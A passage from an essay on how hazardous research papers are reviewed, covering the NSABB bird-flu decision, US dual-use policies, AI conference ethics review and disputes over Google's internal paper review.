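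The board did poorly on consistency, and it partly admitted this. It noted that no specific guidelines existed for analysing the risks and benefits of such influenza studies, so neither author could have predicted the decision. Two voting members picked at random would have disagreed about Fouchier's paper 47% of the time, which is close to the figure for IRB chairs judging electromyography in children. Much of this disagreement concerned facts, such as how soon anyone could misuse the results. Ines's company could settle a similar question by having testers try her recipe on a model of a water plant, but nobody could safely run the equivalent test with a pandemic virus.

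A broad range of experts and officials, including some from abroad, were represented, but the public had to rely on them because the session was closed. Nothing in the published record obviously breaches Leventhal's criterion of ethicality.

The fiercest dispute was over whether NIH had biased the board's meeting. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes a letter to NIH from Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, saying that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". (Osterholm directs the centre that runs CIDRAP's news service.) He also called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless", according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government,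 replied that officials had no "right answer" in mind. In CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, she adds that Osterholm had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the revised papers rather than reconsider the originals.

Patterson may well have been right. Six members dissented and the board published their reasons, which would have been unlikely if the process had been rigged. But NIH had paid for both studies, so it appeared to have an interest in the result, and its staff had chosen the speakers. Because the meeting was closed, outsiders could not judge whether the speakers were one-sided, and NIH had no good way to disprove the charge. A review body that must work in secret therefore has a greater need than an IRB to keep the people who set its agenda independent of the people who gain from its decisions.

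The authors argued their case openly and, as far as the public record shows, did not try to bypass the board. This is weak evidence that researchers will accept such reviews, because the journals already had the papers and many science reporters were watching, which made evasion much harder than it would be for Ines.

### What life scientists say about oversight

The main survey of life scientists predates the influenza dispute. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports how members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science answered in 2007. It found signs of considerable support for oversight that scientists develop and run themselves. Respondents also wanted clearer information about which research was of concern and what they could do about it. FAS's *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released* notes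 that some had already changed their work because they feared misuse, although no rule required them to.

The organisers invited 10,000 scientists, and 1,570 of them (15.7%) completed the questionnaire, according to the National Academies. With so few replies, the results are weak evidence about scientists in general. If 60% of those who replied had supported some measure, support among all 10,000 could have been anywhere from 9%, if everyone who didn't reply opposed it, to 94%, if they all supported it. The true figure would probably be well inside that range, but scientists who already worry about misuse are more likely to answer a survey about it. Ronald Atlas, who presented the findings, gave a similar warning. The respondents' preference for self-government is what one would expect of any profession, and it doesn't show that scientists would protect the public adequately.

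There is even less evidence about the university committees that review dual-use research. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants discussed a new federal policy that their institutions would soon have to apply. They supported its aims but complained that it left key terms undefined and that agencies had given them no practical guidance. Some said people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". One feared that two institutions would interpret the same rules in opposite ways.

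The organisers chose participants for variety and invited them through professional networks, so the workshop has no response rate and can't show how common these opinions are. Many participants also apply the rules to other people's research. Their complaint still matters for researchers, because a vague rule is a bigger problem when the panel's reasons are secret. An author can often guess why a panel refused her paper if she knows the rule, or work out what the rule means in practice if she has seen the panel's reasons. Without either, she can't tell whether the panel decided carefully or arbitrarily.

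Gillum and colleagues also cite earlier studies of laboratories. One found that senior scientists with high standing often resist safety requirements. Another suggests that researchers may disregard policies they consider impractical or badly designed. A hazard panel might get candid answers on its forms from junior staff but learn little from the famous head of a team, who risks little by ignoring it.

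### American rules since 2012

The US government published its first policy on dual-use research the day before the board's vote on the influenza papers. It was meant to identify hazards early in a project, when researchers have less to lose, instead of when a paper is ready. A 2014 policy gave universities a share of the oversight, and guidance in 2017 covered potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the White House replaced these with a single policy. The new rules would have put more studies through special review but were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter control, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus, but he was disappointed that the government would not give the public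 detailed information about risky research.

That policy never really took effect, because an executive order rescinded it in May 2025. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes biological agents more dangerous, and called for new rules. The White House approved these in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding for such research outright. If a project might fall under the ban but probably doesn't have to, the scientist and a committee at her institution assess its risks and benefits, and a single national board then advises the funding agency. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or body on a list of concern, so it would not cover Ines.

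As a procedure, the policy improves on the 2012 arrangements in some respects. The national board must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It should advise within 90 days where practicable, and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. Scientists have some voice because they help write the assessment the board reads, but the policy gives them no right to address the board or appeal its advice.

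Its treatment of candour is severe. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the national board may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. A scientist who gave three false answers in separate years, each with a 25% chance of an audit, would have a 58% chance of facing at least one:

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

The board could also audit far fewer, and an auditor who reads a misleading proposal may be misled too. Offenders can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Someone who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can face the same penalty, even if she never intended to do that work. This gives scientists a reason to watch for hazards, but it may also tempt those who notice a problem late to hope that nobody else does.

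The new system also had not fully replaced the suspension by late 2026. Funding agencies had until mid-October to set up the national board and until mid-November to issue guidance. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects it had already flagged would stay on hold until it had set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that runs to the second half of November, still described them as paused. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Scientists who had rated prompt review above everything else in the IRB surveys would have disliked a pause of more than a year.

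Researchers' reactions have been mixed. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were so broad that the ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Some of these critics support stricter oversight. Much of their criticism concerns unclear wording, which the government could fix without revealing secrets.

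Consulting researchers about rules is also safe, even when explaining a particular decision may not be. For a separate policy on laboratory safety, NIH held six regional listening sessions, took comments online and then published a draft for more comments (*Request for Comment*, 2026). An AI company could let its researchers debate the wording of its hazard rules in the same way, since they can discuss what should count as a dangerous recipe without seeing one.

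### Giving reasons without giving away the hazard

After a panel has decided about a particular paper, it can still partly explain its decision. Nobody appears to have tested how researchers respond to the arrangements below, so the case for each relies on general evidence about explanation and voice.

The simplest option is to give the reasons to the author alone. Ines wrote the recipe, so the panel reveals nothing new by pointing to the paragraph that contains it. It may reveal more by explaining why the paragraph matters, for example that a criminal group has been looking for this method. A reviewer could tell her in person, or let her read a memo at the office without keeping a copy. The precaution is worthwhile because documents can leak. Osterholm sent his letter only to NIH staff and fellow board members, and it soon reached the news desks of *Science* and *Nature*.

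Private reasons are less fair than public ones. Ines couldn't show them to a colleague who might spot a mistake, and the next author would learn nothing from them. Her co-authors, who also know about the second dataset, would know only that the panel had cut the recipe. A dishonest author could use the reasons as a guide to what reviewers look for. The panel may be unable to tell Ines some reasons at all, if they come from a government that shares its intelligence only with people who hold a security clearance. The panel should then at least tell her that it is relying on something she can't see.

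An appeal panel whose members may see everything would correct more mistakes, but more people would know the secret. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking a paper (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be 4.9% with five reviewers and 7.7% with three more on appeal. The added risk applies only to papers that authors appeal, and a company can reduce it by choosing panel members who already handle such material.

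That choice has its own drawbacks for fairness. People who hold clearances may share the first panel's outlook, and few plant operators would be among them. Ines would also have to answer evidence that she had not seen. The company could appoint someone with access to all of it to argue her side, but this advocate couldn't ask her about the secret parts, and she might be the only person able to rebut them. Osterholm's complaint suggests that the author, and any reviewer who dissented from the original decision, should each be able to choose a speaker, so that the research director doesn't control what the appeal panel hears.

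Publishing statistics on a panel's decisions, delays and appeals reveals much less secret information. The statistics could show whether intern-led papers fared worse than those of well-known teams, and whether appealing was worthwhile. But when there are few cases, they can also identify people. If a company reports that it withheld one paper on industrial control systems in the spring, and Ines's name disappears from a conference programme, a rival can guess what she found. Reporting once a year and in broad categories would help, but it would make unequal treatment harder to see. Ines can't learn from even detailed figures whether the panel was right about her recipe, because a panel that withheld ten harmless papers would publish the same number as one that withheld ten dangerous ones.

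Since June 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has posted the membership of the biosafety committees registered with it and has expected institutions to publish the minutes of their meetings, according to Harvard Medical School. These committees mostly deal with the safe handling of biological material, and a hazard panel would have to cut more from its minutes. Publishing reviewers' names would let researchers check for conflicts of interest, but thieves would also learn whose computers to attack, and junior reviewers might be more reluctant to criticise a powerful colleague.

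Finally, a panel can delay its explanation until the danger has passed. This suits software well. Once the manufacturer has repaired the control system, the company could publish the recipe, the panel's reasons and the date Ines first submitted the paper. That date would protect some of her credit for the discovery. Reviewers might also write more careful reasons if they knew those reasons would eventually be published. Ines would still miss the conference, and plants that are slow to install the repair would still be exposed when the recipe came out. If a rival published first, proof of her earlier submission might not make up for it.

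Delay works less well for a pathogen, because nobody can patch the human body like software, and a vaccine may take years or never come. A promise to explain "when it is safe" might therefore never be fulfilled. The panel could instead commit to reconsidering the secrecy on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, and telling the author what it decides. This would add to the reviewers' work, but the author would no longer have to persuade anyone to reopen the case.

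## Ethics review among AI researchers

Since about 2020, some universities and AI conferences have reviewed research for harm to society. Institutional review boards (IRBs) do not assess such harm, and many AI studies have no human participants for an IRB to protect. The new reviews mostly concern milder risks than an attack on a water plant, such as biased data or lost privacy, but they are the best public evidence of how AI researchers respond when others question the effects of their work.

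### What researchers said in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about review before most of them had experienced any. In September and October 2019, the team contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

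They asked 373 of the respondents about "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication when work has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion would include the lead and senior authors and last at least an hour, and it could lead to real decisions, such as leaving out parts of the research. Taking the burden into account, 20% strongly agreed that research institutions, including companies, should practise such review, and 39% somewhat agreed. Another 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed and 6% didn't know.

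The definition doesn't specify who would decide. A respondent could agree while imagining that Ines and her senior colleagues talk for an hour and then decide for themselves. The 59% is therefore weak evidence that respondents support a panel that can overrule authors, and a third objected even to the discussion.

Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. A 4 meant researchers need a very strong reason not to share something, and a 5 meant they must always share it. Detailed descriptions of methods averaged 4.52, and trained models averaged 3.46. Ines's panel might therefore meet less resistance if it withheld her retrained model than if it cut her recipe. But withholding only the model would achieve little, because anyone with the recipe could rebuild it in two days.

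Zhang and colleagues also asked how much respondents would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal):

| Organisation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Scientific associations outside government | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental research organisation, similar to CERN | 2.08 |
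| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI (companies, academics and civil society groups) | 1.89 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |

A panel run by a scientific association might start with more goodwill than a company's own panel. But trusting an organisation to steer AI in general is different from trusting it to judge a paper, and these averages don't show how much company researchers trusted their own employer.

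The survey is dated. When it was conducted, the best-known case of withholding was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages because it feared malicious use. Models have since become far more capable, which may have made researchers more willing to accept review or more suspicious of whoever controls it. No later survey seems to have repeated the question.

### Stanford's condition for funding

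Stanford University and an institute that funds AI research there began the Ethics and Society Review in 2020. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain that they attached the review to grants because funding is one of the few ways a university can influence AI researchers, and most AI research at Stanford never goes to an institutional review board.

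Researchers first submit a statement, at least a page long, with their grant application. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and the design decisions that will reduce those risks. The institute then judges the applications on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from departments such as computer science, medicine and philosophy. At least two members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but the researchers see only the comments.

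The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, clears some projects and asks the other teams to respond. The panel's chairs then handle the correspondence, which may take several rounds, so that the members who wrote the first comments can stay anonymous and avoid damaging relations with colleagues. The panel then makes a recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision and releases the money only when the process is complete.

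One team in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure stress at work without invasive sensors. In their statement, the researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After meeting one of the chairs, the researchers described how they would protect the data and promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

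In many early statements, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring them to say what they would do about each risk. Authors have a similar opportunity to play down a risk when a hazard form requires them to score the likelihood of misuse, as the Meselson Center's does.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Reviewers can evidently identify some of the risks that researchers leave out, at least when the risk follows from the general idea of a project, but they would have found it much harder to guess that Ines has a second dataset.

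### How the grant-holders reacted

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the 35 lead researchers of the small projects, and 23 responded. Everyone who answered was willing to submit future projects to the panel (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), and 58% thought it had influenced their project's design (37% to 77%). The confidence intervals are from the journal version, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues' *Ethics and Society Review* (2021).

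The 100% includes people who would return only if the university required it. Among researchers whom the panel had cleared without asking for a response, 37% chose that answer, which sounds more like grudging than willing compliance. All of those who had to respond said they would return voluntarily. Perhaps the conversation won them over, but there were only about six of them. If each had the same 63% chance of choosing "voluntarily" as the others, all six would do so about 6% of the time:

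0.63⁶ ≈ 0.06

The interviews help explain the difference. The panel had asked an earth scientist how the team would share its findings on sea level with nearby indigenous communities. The scientist replied that communities near an ice sheet didn't face more sea level rise than others, and the panel dropped the question. The scientist valued dealing with "real people" who could accept such an answer, and said that having to fill in something anyway would have felt like serving a bureaucracy. An engineer did feel that way about the last round of questions, saying that it was never going to change the research design and seemed like "busy work".

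In the survey, 20 people agreed that the panel should be able to reject proposals, five were neutral and one disagreed. This is closer to support for a veto than anything in Zhang's survey. Support was more qualified in the interviews, where five of the 11 people who agreed strongly urged the panel to work with researchers first, and to reject a proposal only if the researchers wouldn't engage with its recommendations. Engineers were the most hesitant. A medical researcher pointed out that the panel would not suffer if a project it had approved caused harm, and questioned how much authority it should have without that responsibility.

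There are several reasons to expect such favourable answers even if researchers would resent a stricter panel. The institute already wanted to fund everyone in the survey, and the panel stopped none of them. Some had applied partly because the programme included ethics review. Writing a page is little work for a grant, and 73% thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, so it also served their interests. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that participants had selected themselves into the programme and that the study measured attitudes only after the review. But the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding institute, which may have made it easier to complain.

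### Lessons after five years

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million in funding. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants, and members of the review described the lessons in a submission to the National Science Foundation. They found that researchers without ethics training needed a good template with common risks and questions to consider. This matches the main request in the early interviews, where several people found the original prompt too vague. They also recommended coaching researchers before a project starts, instead of merely judging them. The organisers had found coaching hard at first because academics on the panel tended to act as if they were reviewing a paper.

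Making the review compulsory brought in researchers who would never have volunteered for it, but it also required more of reviewers' time and expertise. The submission therefore suggests that other funders add one or two people to an existing panel instead of creating a separate one. It gives no new figures on how researchers felt, and it recommends its writers' own method.

One of its examples is unusually close to Ines's case. A team planned an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. Using the examples in the template, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted officials, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the panel for help,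 which led the panel to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

These researchers disclosed a hazard without being asked and then requested more review. They had little to lose, since they had not yet built the tool and the panel was offering help. But Ines has finished her work, and her panel may take away more if she discloses more.

### Impact statements and ethics flags at conferences

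In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, both good and bad, which drew praise and criticism. According to *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post, the conference also appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers to examine papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. Accounts differ on whether papers could be rejected on ethical grounds that year. Zhang and colleagues write that the conference rejected four, but *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* lists the possibility of such rejections among the changes NeurIPS made in 2021.

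That year NeurIPS also stopped requiring the statement and instead encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, giving them a checklist and ethics guidelines. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. NeurIPS described these reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and in most of them the reviewers asked only for more discussion or modest changes. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and the authors did so in all eight cases. They rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the changes in time.

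Authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews. This may not indicate hostility, because the conference also gave ethics reviews to papers it was unlikely to accept, whose authors had less reason to reply. Many flags were also mistaken. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented. Among papers with two ethics reviews, at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61%, and in 58% of those neither did. Both therefore saw no issue in about 35% of the papers:

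0.61 × 0.58 ≈ 0.35

Authors may have experienced an ethics flag as a penalty. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% overall. This doesn't prove that flags reduced papers' chances of acceptance, since some reviewers flagged papers they already disliked. But an author whose flagged paper was rejected could not easily tell whether the flag had contributed to the rejection.

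A year later, people were still unsure whether ethical problems alone could get a technically sound paper rejected. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track, over 112 of them without explanation. The form gave reviewers no space for comments. Of the flagged papers, 103 had no apparent ethical issue. An author with an unexplained flag is in much the same position as Ines with a one-line refusal, but here no dangerous information justified withholding the reasons.

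In 2023, NeurIPS made reviewers in the main track name at least one area of concern. The share of all submissions that reviewers flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. NeurIPS (2023) attributed this to researchers taking ethics more seriously, but reviewers may instead have become more selective.

NeurIPS's ethics review policy was still mild in 2026. Ethics reviewers only advise the ordinary programme committee, which makes every decision (NeurIPS, 2026). The committee may reject a paper for grossly violating the code of ethics, but this is rare, and in past cases the organisers gave authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The conference doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors can decide whether to publish its ethics reviews. These rules spare authors embarrassment and give them a way to correct the problem. NeurIPS also has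 to apply them to many more papers than before, since submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

### What authors do after a rejection

The strongest recent evidence concerns what authors do rather than what they say. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, used them to see what became of flagged papers. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Over the whole period, ICLR rejected 1,857 flagged papers or their authors withdrew them. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 and compared the relevant parts by hand:

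| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in how the authors discussed the work | 153 | 34% |
| In methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

They also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found the pattern that deterrence theory predicts. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some of these concessions were missing from the next version, which went to new reviewers who might not know about the flag.

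However, the 83% who didn't change their methods or procedures were not all evading review. Some flags were surely mistaken, as at NeurIPS. Even if a third of them were, and every substantive change answered a sound flag, only about 26% of the sound flags would have led to such a change:

76 ÷ (446 × ⅔) ≈ 0.26

Other authors may have been unable to change a study they had already finished, and sometimes the reviewer only wanted a better discussion of its risks. The sample also leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, and the comparison can't show that flags caused the changes authors made. The four coders met regularly to align their judgements, but the paper doesn't give their rate of agreement.

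Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to give interviews, but only three did. One called peer review an "editorial process". Another, who had rewritten the introduction but barely changed the methods, compared it to a coin flip. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could easily dismiss it as one person's opinion.

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence. Authors would say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern, and an independent ethics reviewer would assess their response without seeing the first review. This would make it harder for authors to quietly drop a concession, and a mistaken flag would not bind the next conference. The system would still depend on authors reporting their own flags. A company could do the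 same for hazard review more easily by keeping its own record of earlier versions, but the record would only help with papers that pass through the company again. It would not stop Ines's co-author at a university from submitting the recipe elsewhere.

### Why Stanford's review looks more successful

At Stanford, 58% of researchers said that review had influenced their design, while only 17% of the ICLR papers changed in substance. Much of this gap may arise because the Stanford figure measures reported influence and the ICLR figure measures actual changes. When interviewers asked Stanford's researchers for particulars, only four of 16 could name a concrete change, and another six thought it was too early in their projects to tell.

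Timing probably explains some of the rest. One Stanford researcher couldn't act on the panel's comments because the team had already collected the data in question, and most conference authors are in that position. The Stanford panel also kept its leverage until it was satisfied, whereas a conference loses it by rejecting a paper. Stanford researchers could reply to the panel's chairs and sometimes meet them, while ICLR authors dealt with anonymous reviewers who were mostly discussing something else.

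We can learn little from this about how AI researchers respond to a refusal, because they have hardly ever received one. The pattern is similar at other conferences. At NAACL, a language technology conference, ethics reviewers examined about 150 flagged papers in 2021 (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021, *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*).

| Review | Cases | Conditional acceptance or request for a response | Refused on ethical grounds |
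|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, first year | 41 proposals | 16 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 flagged papers | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | about 150 flagged papers | 7 | 1 of those 7 |

Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that fair process matters most when the result is bad. If so, the Stanford reviews were a poor test of it, because the researchers surveyed had kept their grants. Courtesy might matter more to Ines than it did to them, and she would probably be less willing to return. At least one member of the Stanford panel wanted to veto several projects. If the rest of the panel had agreed, the survey could have asked researchers who had lost their grants whether they would submit to the panel again.

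## Lawyers, communications staff and peers as reviewers of AI papers

Stanford's panel and the AI conferences hardly ever refused anyone, but AI companies have blocked, delayed and rewritten papers. The reviewers were often managers, lawyers or communications staff, and they were often protecting the company. If Ines's own employer had released the model in her paper, the company would have three possible reasons to hold the paper back: criminals could use the recipe, rivals could learn from her training method, and the result would make the company look careless.

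Most of what the public knows about such reviews comes from journalists, who mainly hear from researchers with a grievance. Cases go unreported when a reviewer and an author quietly agree to cut a dangerous paragraph, or when an author gives in and says nothing. The cases below therefore show how company review can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google already checked its scientists' papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 it also began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, 2020). Employees told Reuters that the policy began in June. The dozens of listed subjects included face analysis, China, the oil industry, religion, insurance and bias in Google's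 own services.

An internal page explained that the review was needed because projects that looked inoffensive increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reputational issues would be outside a hazard panel's remit, and the page did not state which of the four concerns would take priority if they conflicted.

Dave and Dastin found three papers that changed after company reviewers intervened. The first was about software that recommends videos and other content. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that such software could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead said it could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors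 also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. According to a source, the second paper's authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, and its authors removed a discussion of the legal risks.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, objected to the grounds for these decisions. She said that if researchers working within their expertise were not allowed to publish for reasons inconsistent with good peer review, the company had a serious problem of censorship. More courteous reviewers would not have resolved her objection. One employee described the review of the third paper as a "long-haul" with more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. The researchers therefore had plenty of chances to make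 their case, but in Mitchell's view the reviewers were still applying the wrong criteria.

Google declined to comment on the story, though it said on its website that its scientists had "substantial" freedom. Jeff Dean, who oversaw the research division, said it had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three altered papers would be at most 1.5% of those. But those three are only the ones the reporters could find, and because the policy applied before research began, it may also have discouraged an unknown number of projects.

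### Timnit Gebru's exit

Timnit Gebru, who led the ethics team with Mitchell, co-wrote a paper arguing that AI systems that generate language could disadvantage marginalised people. Google ordered her not to publish it, and she left in December 2020. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned the order, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought it forward. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

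Dean gave scientific reasons for the company's decision. In December he said the paper dwelt on possible harms without discussing ongoing work to reduce them. In February 2021 he told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's efforts to cut emissions, according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Gebru defended the citation and pointed out that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper.

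Any competent peer reviewer might raise Dean's objection about the figure, and he may have been right. An independent specialist could have checked the number, and the authors could then have corrected it. A wrong figure is usually a reason to revise a paper rather than suppress it. Dean's complaint that the authors had overlooked Google's own efforts is harder to separate from the company's interests. Freedom from bias is one of Leventhal's criteria, and an executive was judging a paper critical of a technology that his employer sold.

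According to an email from Dean to staff that became public, Gebru also said she would stay at Google only if it identified everyone consulted about her paper and disclosed exactly what they had said. Anonymity protects junior reviewers, but an author who doesn't know whether an objection came from a specialist or a publicist can't judge how much weight to give it. Google could have told her the reviewers' roles without giving their names.

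Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed an open letter supporting Gebru. She accused the company of reviewing her work differently because she is a Black woman. Google could have tested this charge of inconsistency by comparing how it treated similar papers. The paper was still published, without Google's name on it, and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said through a lawyer that Google had ordered the removal of her real name. By then Google had fired her for moving electronic files outside the company. She said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

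The order not to publish therefore failed even to keep the research from the public. The paper probably reached far more readers than it would otherwise have had, and Google lost both leaders of the team it relied on to find such problems early. A similar dispute over Ines's paper would have worse consequences, because it would tell criminals that a dangerous recipe exists and is worth finding, whereas drawing readers to a paper about bias does not harm the people it concerns.

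### Nicholas Carlini's email about lawyers' edits

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the third altered paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. On 8 February 2021, he emailed hundreds of colleagues and called the changes that company lawyers had made to the paper "deeply insidious". When academics call something worrying and a lawyer makes them change it to sound nicer, he wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in".

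Google disputed this. It said that it had no objection to the paper's subject, but had found legal terms used inaccurately and had therefore edited the paper thoroughly. Carlini's list of the edits, as Reuters reported it, makes it possible to check this explanation against each of them:

| Required edit | Does correcting legal terms explain it? |
|---|---|
| Remove the word "breach" | Plausibly, since it can imply that someone broke a law or a contract. |
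| Remove the word "sensitive" | Plausibly, since privacy law gives special protection to some kinds of data. |
| Delete the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content | Partly. Whether copying is unlawful is a legal question, but whether the text appeared is a matter of fact. |
| Change "dangers" to "risks" | Hardly, since neither is a precise legal term in this setting. |
| Change "concerns" to "considerations" | No. |
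| Delete references to Google technology | No. |

Google's account fits the top of the list much better than the bottom. Even at the top, the reason for an edit could be unclear. A lawyer may delete "breach" because a computer scientist has misused it, or because a plaintiff could quote it in court as the company's admission. The authors could not tell from the edit which reason applied. If Google had sent the corrections of legal terms separately, with a sentence explaining each, Carlini might have accepted them and objected only to the rest.

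This paper was also the closest of the three to hazard review, because it described an attack that can extract people's private information from a language model. The lawyers' edits that Reuters reported changed adjectives, product names and statements about the law, all of which mattered to the company, but removed none of the method, which a malicious reader could use. The lawyers may have been right to leave the method in, since researchers need to understand an attack to prevent it. But the episode shows that a company can review a paper about a hazard at great length without focusing on the hazard.

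### What Google promised

Google's research executives tried to regain staff trust at a meeting later that month. According to Reuters, Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing", and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and guide scientists through review. She said everyone would have it by the end of June and most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that the company had to get used to the discomfort of self-critical research.

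Google also put Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice presidents, in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as racial bias in algorithms. She asked staff to hold her fully responsible for turning the situation around. A consulting firm was to audit racial equity.

Clearer rules would have helped authors predict whether their papers needed review, and a questionnaire resembles the first stage of the Meselson Center's procedure. Those reforms dealt with confusion and delay, but Mitchell and Carlini had complained that lawyers and managers could change scientific claims to suit the company. The reported promises included no appeal to anyone outside the management line and no limit on what lawyers could edit, so an author whose paper received the same edits under the new process would have had much the same grievance.

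### Papers held back for commercial reasons

By 2025 the main issue at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was competition. That spring the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers faced a six-month embargo (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The scientists said the rules were meant to protect the company's lead.

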